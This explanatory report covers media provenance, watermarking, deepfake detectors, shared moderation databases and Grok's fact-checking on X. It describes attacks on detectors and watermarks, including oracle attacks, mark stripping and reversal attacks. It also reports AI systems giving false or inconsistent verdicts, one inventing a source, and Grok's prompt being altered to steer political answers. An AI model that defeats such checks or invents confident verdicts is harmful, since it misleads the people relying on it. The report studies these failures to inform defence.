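Issuers can also revoke a certificate, for example after its signing key is stolen. To keep earlier pictures valid, the signing software can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that returns a signed record of the time. If the time-stamp shows that the certificate was valid when the camera signed, the picture remains valid after the revocation. This works well for a stolen key because the forgeries come after the theft, but it works badly when the camera was faulty from the start, since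 genuine pictures and forgeries then date from the same days.

### Nikon's nine days

Nikon added image signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025, saying it wanted to protect people from the harm falsified images cause. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA support onto the Z6 III's memory card. He then used the multiple-exposure function, which blends several shots into one, to combine that file with a black frame. The black frame added nothing visible, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph without Horshack having to break the cryptography.

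Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, and its suspension notice appeared in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) the next day. Over the following weeks, Horshack converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format and got his Z6 III to sign that too.

Nikon then emailed its customers to say it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces the email, in which Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon had little choice, because a signature on the pug image looked the same as one on a news photograph. Photographers who had used the function properly therefore lost their proof too.

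The revocation did not take full effect, either. A camera that already held a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, and Nikon's manual warns that an unconnected camera continues to display a revoked certificate as valid. PetaPixel reports that the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting, so Horshack's forgeries passed by default. Turning on the revocation check made them fail, but it would also reject genuine pictures signed with the revoked certificates.

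That default fits C2PA's design, in which time-stamps are meant to save checking software from querying an online service about every certificate. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the revocation check on by default, and said Nikon had done everything it could. A newspaper defending the authenticity of a Z6 III picture from those nine days would have had to use its picture desk's older methods.

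### Watermarks

A manifest is easy to lose even when nobody is attacking it, whereas a watermark can survive a screenshot. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that the download button in OpenAI's video generator Sora kept the manifest, but the browser's "Save as" command dropped it. C2PA also acknowledges that its standard does not protect against someone removing the manifest entirely.

Google's engineers describe their own watermark in *SynthID-Image* (2025). After a generator finishes a picture, a program called an encoder makes small changes across it that people can't see, and a matching decoder later looks for the pattern. Because the encoder works on the finished picture, it can serve any generator, which helps explain how OpenAI and others could adopt it. Google has to decide how strong a trace counts as a mark and when the decoder should give no verdict. A looser threshold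 finds more marks in cropped or compressed copies but also flags more pictures that never had one. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026).

Google controls the decoder, and there are good reasons to limit its use. In what security researchers call an oracle attack, someone changes a marked picture slightly, runs it through the detector, and repeats until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. Google's detector has been open to the public since October. Outsiders can now test it on pictures whose origin they know, but they still have to trust its result for any other picture.

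Such a test exposed a serious fault in July 2026, after the fact-checking site Lead Stories noticed that Google's Gemini chatbot, which could call the SynthID detector, gave contradictory answers about the same video. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) describes uploading files in pairs in four separate chats, using an AI picture and an AI video he had made and a real photograph and a real video he had taken. Each time, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when he asked about the second. It reported a watermark in a real photograph uploaded after an AI picture, and no watermark in an AI video uploaded after a real one. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem worldwide. The fault appears to have been in the chatbot rather than the watermark, but anyone who checked several files in one chat could have received a wrong answer backed by Google's authority.

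Even with a perfect detector, a missing watermark does not show that a picture is real, because someone may have removed it. The winning entry in a 2024 competition, cited by Young and colleagues, removed invisible watermarks almost completely with little loss of image quality.

A missing watermark is stronger evidence that a picture is real when more fakes carry one. Suppose 60% of fakes have a readable watermark, no real pictures do, and a picture is equally likely to be real or fake. If the detector finds no watermark, the chance that the picture is fake falls from 50% to 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. But someone who sets out to deceive will choose a generator that doesn't add watermarks. If hardly any deliberate fakes have one, not finding a watermark leaves the chance close to 50%.

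### Making a real photograph look fake

Young and colleagues imagined an AI company that uses every available method at once. It signs each file in a secure data centre, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, a kind of hash that stays the same after small edits. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might encounter after attacks, errors and ordinary editing. Only 20 justified high confidence. In all of these, either the original manifest was still attached and valid, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint alone never justified high confidence, because different pictures can produce the same fingerprint.

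Young and colleagues' most troubling examples are what they call reversal attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. An attacker can take a genuine photograph and erase a trivial detail with an AI tool, which correctly marks the result as AI-edited. A checker that reads only the watermark may then report the whole photograph as AI-generated or modified. Readers will probably dismiss the event in the picture, even though nobody has forged anything. Young and colleagues recommend showing a small copy of the original and the exact area of the edit, so that readers can judge whether the edit matters.

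An attacker can also discredit a real photograph without altering it. The attacker gives the photograph to an image generator and asks for a very similar image. A detector correctly identifies the copy as synthetic, and the attacker presents that result as evidence that the original is fake.

An attacker can strip the marks from an AI picture, take a screenshot and use a stolen certificate to sign the screenshot as a camera photograph. The checks will detect this only if somebody has noticed the theft and C2PA or the issuer has acted on it. An attacker could also overload a checking service just before releasing a fake, which would matter most when many newsrooms depend on the same one.

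Young and colleagues want public tools to show only high-confidence results and leave weaker clues to forensic experts. That would prevent many false accusations, but most files would get no verdict until signing becomes common. They also argue that a signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. Microsoft helped create the signing standard, so it has an interest in that conclusion, although the reversal attacks support it.

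The people who most need file signing may not have it. Someone who films police violence on an old phone has no signature to show, so a system that protects newspapers could make it easier to dismiss such witnesses. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that the absence of C2PA data can itself lower trust in a file, and Young and colleagues expect suspicion of unsigned media to grow as signing spreads.

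### Do the labels reach anyone?

In February 2026, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live uses of Content Credentials. This is a count of organisations, so it does not show how often readers see a picture with its record intact. The British government began a trial on some of its own content in October, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

The Washington Post uploaded a signed AI video to eight major social networks, according to its report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that AI had made it, and viewers had to open the description to see this. All eight removed the signed record, so nobody could check the video's origin afterwards.

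Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

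The generators were also a weak point. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools, so they missed only content from Google's or Meta's. Meta's generator did not appear to attach Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. It used a simpler, unsigned label that Instagram recognised on some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The test was easy because all five platforms had promised to label synthetic content and the files came from well-known generators.

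Some of these promises are now legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, California has required AI companies with at least a million users to put hidden marks in the content their systems generate and offer the public a free way to detect it. The EU's AI Act introduced marking and labelling duties on the same day, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. Companies had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way. To comply, OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October.

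Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen AI companies soon after the August deadline. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised all the images from its own generator, which should be the easiest task. The California law also leaves it to each company to identify its own output. A reader who suspects a picture but doesn't know which generator made it may need to try a dozen sites, and a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing fake would control the tool that could expose it.

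From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep and show provenance data, and from 2028 new cameras and phones must offer to record it. The law calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, but Young and colleagues say no current method meets this standard against a skilled attacker. They also worry that platforms will have to display any data in a widely adopted format, including unsigned camera metadata. Anyone can edit this metadata to change a photograph's date, and a platform's label would then make the false date more credible.

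### Detectors and the base rate

Developers build a detector by training a classifier to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. The classifier learns from traces that generators leave, such as unnatural textures or noise that differs from a camera sensor's. A new generator leaves different traces, so a detector that wasn't trained on its pictures may miss them. The same gap in training data can make several classifiers fail together, and it recurs with each new generator.

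Young and colleagues estimate that a good private detector could be about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators if nobody has tried to fool it. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which the precision of off-the-shelf detectors, the share of flagged pictures that are synthetic, fell below 70% on difficult images from leading generators. Deliberate attacks can do much more damage, cutting the share of fakes that some detectors catch to below 30%. Developers can defend against attacks they anticipate. When Microsoft's researchers trained a detector on examples of one kind of attack, that attack's success rate fell from 41% to 2%.

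Commercial detectors performed unevenly in small tests. Notebookcheck, a technology site, gave six image detectors an AI picture that still had Gemini's visible logo, and two rated it as probably not AI-generated. When Epoch AI, a research group, asked language models to imitate the style of particular writers, three leading text detectors missed an average of 38 of the 297 imitations, or about 13%, according to The Decoder.

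General chatbots are a poor substitute for dedicated verification tools, both for Sora clips and for the war footage that users often ask Grok about on X. In a test by NewsGuard, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of fake videos from Sora, which OpenAI also makes. Grok said one of the videos was authentic because it came from "Sora News", a programme that doesn't exist. Gemini identified all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's own generator, even after the testers removed the visible logo, but it had access to Google's watermark detector. OpenAI had not claimed that ChatGPT could recognise Sora's videos.

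Even a 95% accurate detector can be wrong about most of the pictures it flags. Suppose a news agency receives 10,000 pictures, of which 1% are fake, and the detector is right about 95% of the fakes and 95% of the authentic pictures:

| | Detector calls it fake | Detector calls it authentic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake pictures | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 authentic pictures | 495 | 9,405 |

The detector calls 590 pictures fake, and 495 of them, or 84%, are authentic. In general, if a share p of the pictures are fake, and the detector flags a share s of the fakes and a share f of the authentic pictures, the chance that a flagged picture is really fake is

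ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time if half the pictures were fake, as might be true of pictures that readers send in because they look suspicious. If only 1% were fake but the detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of authentic pictures, its flags would be right about 91% of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often flags are right. A program that called every picture authentic would be 99% accurate at this agency but would catch no fakes.

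If the agency investigates a picture only when two such detectors both flag it, it will wrongly suspect about 25 authentic pictures instead of 495, provided the detectors' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the number will be about 307.

Young and colleagues also warn that as detectors improve, people will trust them more, so the remaining mistakes will do more harm. They regard detectors as useful mainly to forensic experts who know how the tools fail, and as a last resort against fakes from open models that add no marks.

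### When real evidence is called fake

As convincing fakes become common, people can more easily escape blame by calling real evidence fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, which the American Political Science Review published online in 2024. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic largely failed when people saw video of the scandal. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result depended on people believing the video, and they may become less likely to do so as synthetic video improves.

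In August 2024, during the American presidential campaign, Donald Trump wrote on his social network that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and news organisations had their own photographs and videos of the crowd. A signature on the campaign's photograph might have helped, but only with people who trusted the device and its issuer. Recordings of the same scene by many people with different employers and cameras were stronger evidence.

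Such evidence is harder to collect where a government restricts reporters and internet access. Young and colleagues cite a January 2026 Atlantic article on Iran, in which Mahsa Alimardani argued that suspicion of AI manipulation, as well as the manipulation itself, served those with the most to hide.

Having many detectors can make it easier to discredit an authentic photograph, because someone can try one after another and publish only the result that suits them. If twenty detectors each wrongly flag 5% of authentic pictures and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will wrongly flag a given photograph is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Independent errors make it more useful for a newsroom to compare all the results, but they also make it easier to find a single wrong one. A newsroom can limit this problem by deciding in advance which tools it will use and publishing every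 result.

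## Shared moderation databases and scoring tools

A newsroom can compare several tools on one photograph, but a large social network has too many uploads to do that, and many are copies of files that someone has already judged. Platforms therefore reuse judgments. A reviewer at one company labels a file, software turns it into a hash, and other companies check their uploads against that hash. A site can also send each new comment to another company's model and act on the score it returns. Both methods save a lot of work, but they also let one mistake reach many sites.

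### The terrorism database

Hash-sharing began with images of child sexual abuse. In 2009, Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which lets companies block copies of images on lists kept by organisations such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). Almost everyone agrees on what belongs on those lists. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, assessors grade every file by eye and a separate team reviews their work. Even so, in 2008 the IWF mistakenly listed an album cover by the rock band Scorpions. British internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most British users could not edit Wikipedia, as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek recounts in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020).

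The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that began in 2017 with four technology companies, runs a similar database for terrorist and violent extremist material. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) reports 39 members and about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. These hashes represent only about 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images and videos, because one video can circulate in many slightly different versions. For example, 119,764 hashes carry the label for a 2022 killing that the attackers filmed in Udaipur, India.

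GIFCT accepts exact hashes, like those in Content Credentials, and perceptual hashes, which can match a copy even after small edits. But a perceptual hash may also match a news report that shows the same scene.

Only GIFCT's staff and member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access to the database. They can add a file's hash if the file fits GIFCT's published inclusion rules. Outsiders can read those rules and the yearly totals, but they can't look up an entry or see who added it.

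### One wrong label

Suppose a human rights group uploads a video of an attack in Syria to preserve it as evidence, and a reviewer mistakes it for propaganda. (YouTube had deleted more than a hundred thousand videos from one such group, the Syrian Archive, by the time Douek wrote.) The label could then spread as follows:

1. Platform A removes the video and adds its hash to the database, with a label saying that it glorifies terrorism.
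2. The group uploads the video to platform B, whose software computes the hash and finds the match.
3. Platform B sends the video to a human reviewer.
4. The reviewer decides, under platform B's own rules, whether to remove it.

GIFCT emphasises that adding a hash does not automatically remove content from other members' platforms. Platform B can therefore stop the error if it has a reviewer with the time and language skills to judge the video. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion on human rights, warns that smaller platforms are less able to do such reviews and that these systems often leave little room for human judgment.

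A reviewer who disagrees with the label can record the disagreement in the database, and platform A may then withdraw the hash. But at the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, the same share as GIFCT (2025) reported a year earlier. The vast majority of that feedback agreed with the label. For the rest of the hashes, outsiders can't tell whether other members agreed with the label or never checked it.

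The human rights group has to appeal to each platform separately, and may never learn that a shared hash was involved. GIFCT requires its members to handle appeals, but does not mention appeals in its list of reasons a member might remove a hash. Withdrawing the hash would prevent new matches but would not restore copies that other platforms had already removed. Similarly, Nikon's revocations did not reach cameras that stayed offline. If five platforms remove the video because of platform A's label, the group may appear to have lost five separate decisions, although only platform A made the original judgment.

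A label can also outlast the file needed to check it. GIFCT doesn't store the original files, and members delete theirs when their retention periods end. Some members then withdraw the hash, but they aren't required to.

GIFCT's figures do not include an error rate, but they show that about three quarters of the labels describing behaviour are for glorifying terrorist acts, which requires difficult judgments about context. Officials also make mistakes in judging such content. In April 2019, a French police unit asked the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The list included a page of Project Gutenberg's public-domain books and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings.

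### Content cartels and small platforms

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove material or people without adequate oversight. She argues that such arrangements tend to spread from clear categories to contested ones. Companies first cooperated against child abuse images, then cited that success when they extended the approach to terrorist content. By 2020, politicians and researchers were proposing similar cooperation against foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech.

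Mistakes become more likely as categories become harder to define. Yet companies have more reason to act together on controversial material, because no single company then takes all the blame. When they do, users can't easily find out who made a decision, and governments gain a central place to apply pressure. In 2016, technology executives hesitated to build the terrorism database partly because they foresaw such pressure, but they changed their minds after European politicians threatened legislation.

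When platforms act together, weak evidence can also look as if each had confirmed it independently. In 2019, Facebook, Twitter and Google removed accounts that they linked to a Chinese campaign against the Hong Kong protests. Facebook had acted on a tip from Twitter, and Google said its removals were consistent with what the other two had announced, but published no examples. Researchers soon found that Twitter's removals included innocent accounts.

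The main reply, which Douek herself presents sympathetically, is that small platforms could not moderate such material alone. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its system for detecting copyright violations. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with supporters of Islamic State, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. GIFCT's database gave him a way to find propaganda without blocking Arabic altogether. Sharing also limits the movement of banned users to other platforms. When Telegram purged Islamic State accounts, their users moved to the messaging service Riot, and when Riot acted too, they moved to the smaller TamTam, which had less capacity to respond.

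This is a good argument for sharing hashes, but not for keeping outsiders from checking them. A site with one employee benefits most from other companies' labels and is least able to notice when they are wrong. Douek proposes outside oversight rather than abolishing the database.

Since then, GIFCT has met some of her criticisms. GIFCT (2022) reported that its own staff had taken over managing the database from the member companies. It now publishes yearly figures. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, researchers from START, an American terrorism research consortium, led a review that recommended ways to improve transparency and accuracy. The founding companies still have most of the power. GIFCT's *Governance* explains that Meta, Microsoft and YouTube are permanently represented on the board, while other members elect up to two more companies each year. But members apply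 their own rules to matches and can leave, as X did in 2025.

Sharing has also expanded. The terrorism database originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, but now includes other material such as attackers' livestreams and manifestos. Lantern, a separate programme aimed at child sexual exploitation, also lets companies exchange account details and web addresses. Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* counts more than two million such signals by the end of 2025. A wrong account signal can put a person under suspicion on other services, whereas a wrong hash can lead to the removal of their video.

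### Perspective closes

Hashes work only for files that somebody has already judged. To assess new comments, many sites used Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A site sends a comment, and Perspective returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

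Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February. It offers no direct migration help and tells users only that various tools inspired by Perspective are available.

Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. The forum software Discourse had an official plugin that could warn people before they posted or flag comments for moderators. Discourse's staff now recommend moving to another tool.

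Hartmann and colleagues also found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Fifty used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter text for training language models, and 61 to evaluate language models. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of monoculture, each user had good reasons to choose it. It was free, fast and better documented than most commercial rivals, and it let researchers compare their results with earlier ones.

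The scores were less comparable than they looked, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without telling users. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking, although the language models had not changed. Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after the closure.

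Perspective's errors could also go unnoticed when developers used it both to filter a model's training data and to grade the model. In early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. If a developer removes such sentences from the training data, the model may then get a better Perspective score for avoiding a harmless subject.

The scores were also hard to interpret. Jigsaw adjusted them using a set of comments, half of which were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that set, it would mean only about a 32% chance on a forum where 5% of comments are toxic. For the same reason, a good deepfake detector can be wrong about most of the pictures it flags when few of the pictures it checks are fake.

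So the closure does not take away an accurate tool, although Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective outperformed academic hate-speech models in realistic tests. It causes difficulty because sites cannot transfer their settings. A newspaper that held back every comment scoring above 0.8 will need a new threshold, because 0.8 will mean something different in another tool. To choose one, the newspaper needs a sample of comments that its own moderators have judged. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help researchers study the old results but cannot be used to score new comments.

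### Equally accurate models, different verdicts

Choosing a replacement by its overall accuracy leaves much to chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the best freely available model they had found, then ran them on four collections of difficult texts.

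At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of the texts. This figure partly reflects the number of versions, since adding another can raise it but not lower it. An average pair of versions disagreed on 8.3% of the texts. On the disputed texts, the typical split was about 30 versions to 5. In a second experiment, which used a different model trained on data from Jigsaw, 23.9% of the texts were disputed and an average pair disagreed on 6.9%.

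Some disputed texts were hard for people to judge too, but the versions also gave conflicting verdicts on texts that every human annotator had agreed about. In the first experiment, about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men.

These rates probably overstate the disagreement on ordinary posts, because the test texts were chosen to be difficult. On one collection of social media posts, the freely available model was right on only 64.1%, and two retrained versions disagreed on 8.7%. If each version was as accurate as the original, both were wrong on about 32% of the posts, compared with 13% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors would be about 0.8, so a platform that used a retrained version of its model as a second check would still miss most mistakes.

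Newer models seem more consistent. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several models on the rules of the social network Bluesky. The models usually gave the same label, and making the instructions more or less detailed left 95–96% of a model's verdicts unchanged. Telling a model to adopt a persona matters more. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested three models with different personas. For 41–48% of the texts in one hate-speech dataset, depending on the model, the verdict changed under at least one persona. An owner could therefore change many verdicts without retraining the model.

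When every site uses the same model, its mistakes affect the same people everywhere. Suppose 5 of 35 equally accurate models wrongly flag a harmless post, and its author tries ten sites. If each site picks a model at random, the chance that all ten reject the post is (1/7)¹⁰, or about one in 280 million. If all ten share one randomly chosen model, the chance is one in seven. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but when the sites choose separately, the author can almost certainly publish somewhere.

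Variety in moderation across sites also helps someone posting real terrorist propaganda. If each of ten sites independently has a one-in-seven chance of missing it, at least one will miss it about 79% of the time. Variety is therefore more valuable for material people disagree about removing than for material nearly everyone wants removed.

Relying on a single model also hides how close a decision was. Gomez and colleagues point out that this kind of arbitrariness appears only when someone compares several models. An author who appeals a decision made by the only model in use cannot show that an equally accurate one would have allowed the post.

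## Grok as the fact-checker on X

Grok's fact-checks on X are public. When someone asks for one under a post, the verdict appears in the same thread, where the post's author and everyone else can read it. Moderation models usually work out of sight, and people whose posts are removed may never learn which model was used. Elon Musk controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), which gives him power over both the platform where people argue and the tool many of them use to settle the argument.

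### From question to reply

xAI connected Grok to X in March 2025. When a user tags it under a post, the model works from the question, the post and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each user's message. It can also draw on news reports and other posts on X.

Grok's median response time was 59 seconds in the sample that Wack and Warren collected from January and February 2026. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first three months and found a median of 2.68 minutes, although its sample also included requests for jokes and pictures. X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times.

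Bobek and colleagues found that the typical verification request came about six hours after the post went up, when many people had already seen it. Among posts that eventually displayed a Community Note, the median note appeared 21 hours after the post, and in 85.7% of cases somebody had consulted Grok first.

Most of Grok's answers reach few people. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, probably because most replies were deep inside existing threads. A wrong answer therefore usually misleads the person who asked and a few others, while a wrong note, once displayed, appears on the post itself and can mislead everyone who reads it. Viral posts are an exception because hundreds of people may ask Grok the same question under them.

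"Is this true?" was the most common message users sent Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, estimated that fact-checks made up 7.6% of all requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot on the platform. Their February draft counted 1,671,841 such requests in English. The September version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and with two more authors, lowered the count to about 1.56 million.

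### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

For the September version, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the gap of 1.4 percentage points is too small to show that Grok agreed with the fact-checkers less often than they agreed with each other.

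The February draft had been less favourable. On 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *@Grok Is This True?* also tested versions of Grok that developers use directly, without X's bot. These agreed with the fact-checkers more often, and the difference between their agreement rate and the fact-checkers' own was not statistically significant. Some of the bot's errors may therefore have come from how xAI set it up for X and not from the underlying model.

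None of these figures is an accuracy rate. If trained professionals disagree about four posts in ten, many of the posts probably mix true and misleading statements, and no single set of verdicts would satisfy everyone. Grok matches professionals on average but isn't a substitute for them, since most of its answers name no source.

Consulting a second bot helps somewhat, because a contradiction gives the reader a reason to look further. In the February draft, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both rated and opposite verdicts on 13.6%. On the rest, at least one bot presumably gave an intermediate verdict. So when both bots took a clear side, they contradicted each other at least 13.6 / (52.6 + 13.6), or about 21%, of the time. Wack and Warren's 2026 check implies a similar figure of about 18%.

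### The doubted posts that were true

Wack and Warren wanted to know how often people doubt things that are true. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. By contrast, only 8% of verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true", mostly because fact-checkers choose claims that look false. Contributors to Community Notes wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in the sample were accurate, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear publicly, however highly other users rate them.

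A user who doubts an accurate post may therefore get an answer only from Grok. This is probably the best argument for the bot. It answered about thirty questions for every post in the sample that had a displayed note.

The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's own verdicts, so it could be wrong if Grok too readily confirms or rejects what users show it. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of 600 cases, and using its verdicts instead changed the figure only to 50.2%. That check would miss errors that the two models share. A language model also classed 24.4% of users' messages to Grok as rhetorical or as containing no question, as when someone tags Grok to mock whoever wrote a post. Leaving these out raised the share of posts judged true to 53.2%.

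Nearly 90% of the questions were about whether a stated claim was true. Only 5% were about whether a picture or video was authentic, so the overall record could be good even if the record on pictures was poor.

### The airport video

Grok's answers about pictures were unreliable during the Israel-Iran war in June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined about 130,000 of the bot's posts from 12 to 15 June about the conflict. DFRLab is the digital forensics group of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

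An AI-generated video that its uploader said showed the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport got more than 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted the video was real and challenged people to check with Grok. When he asked Grok himself, it contradicted him. Users then tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times.

Grok's replies varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. Some said there was no damage, others said there was, and others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok's replies also cited the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" in the video, but its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note a minute after its earliest known sighting and did so 67 times, but a few later replies still called the footage real.

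Recent news reports sometimes made Grok's answers worse. When users asked about another AI video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok found accurate reports from CNN and CBS News that Iran had struck the city and treated them as confirmation that the video was real. The reports were evidence of an attack, but not evidence that this video showed it. Grok handled a rumour without pictures much better. In more than 170 answers about a claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, it consistently said it could not verify the story.

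Someone who wants a particular verdict from deepfake detectors has to try several tools, but with Grok they could ask the same question again. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of confirming the airport video, someone who asked five times would have had an 84% chance (1 − 0.69⁵) of getting at least one confirmation to share as a screenshot.

xAI has replaced the model several times since then, so these rates describe an old version. Breaking news was still a weakness in March 2026, when Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, listed false answers about the Bondi Beach attack in Australia, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. X's own head of product had begun correcting Grok in public. Mantzarlis advises against trusting the bot on a single fast-moving story, but notes research suggesting that its verdicts are more often right than wrong overall and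 improve with time.

The airport case also shows that Grok and Community Notes are not independent checks. The note improved Grok's answers because it was correct. But in October 2025, Grok told users that footage used by the American news channel MSNBC dated from 2017, citing a Community Note. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, the note was a proposal that other users had not approved, and it contained no evidence for the date. The footage was new, as Grok acknowledged two days later.

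Grok seems to depend on Community Notes, mostly without the reverse being true. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a helpful note, after allowing for the post's popularity and subject. But Grok may be reducing the number of notes it can use. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected Community Notes activity forward from the three months before Grok's launch. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings were below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found a decline, but said they could not show from their data that Grok caused it.

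### Changes to Grok's instructions

The errors so far could have happened under any owner, but the danger of capture depends on who owns Grok. There were several documented attempts to steer its answers in 2025.

In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that said Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

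On 14 May, Grok began raising the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within hours, and many of the replies were deleted. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that an "unauthorized modification" had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person responsible. It promised to start publishing its system prompts and to have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

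Musk also publicly criticized Grok's sources. In June, after the bot cited Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog he has sued, he wrote "Your sourcing is terrible", according to Arab News. He had also accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". By 8 July, xAI had added an instruction to assume that some information from the media is biased, Fortune (2025) reported. Such an instruction directly affects fact-checking because it changes how much weight the model gives to the evidence.

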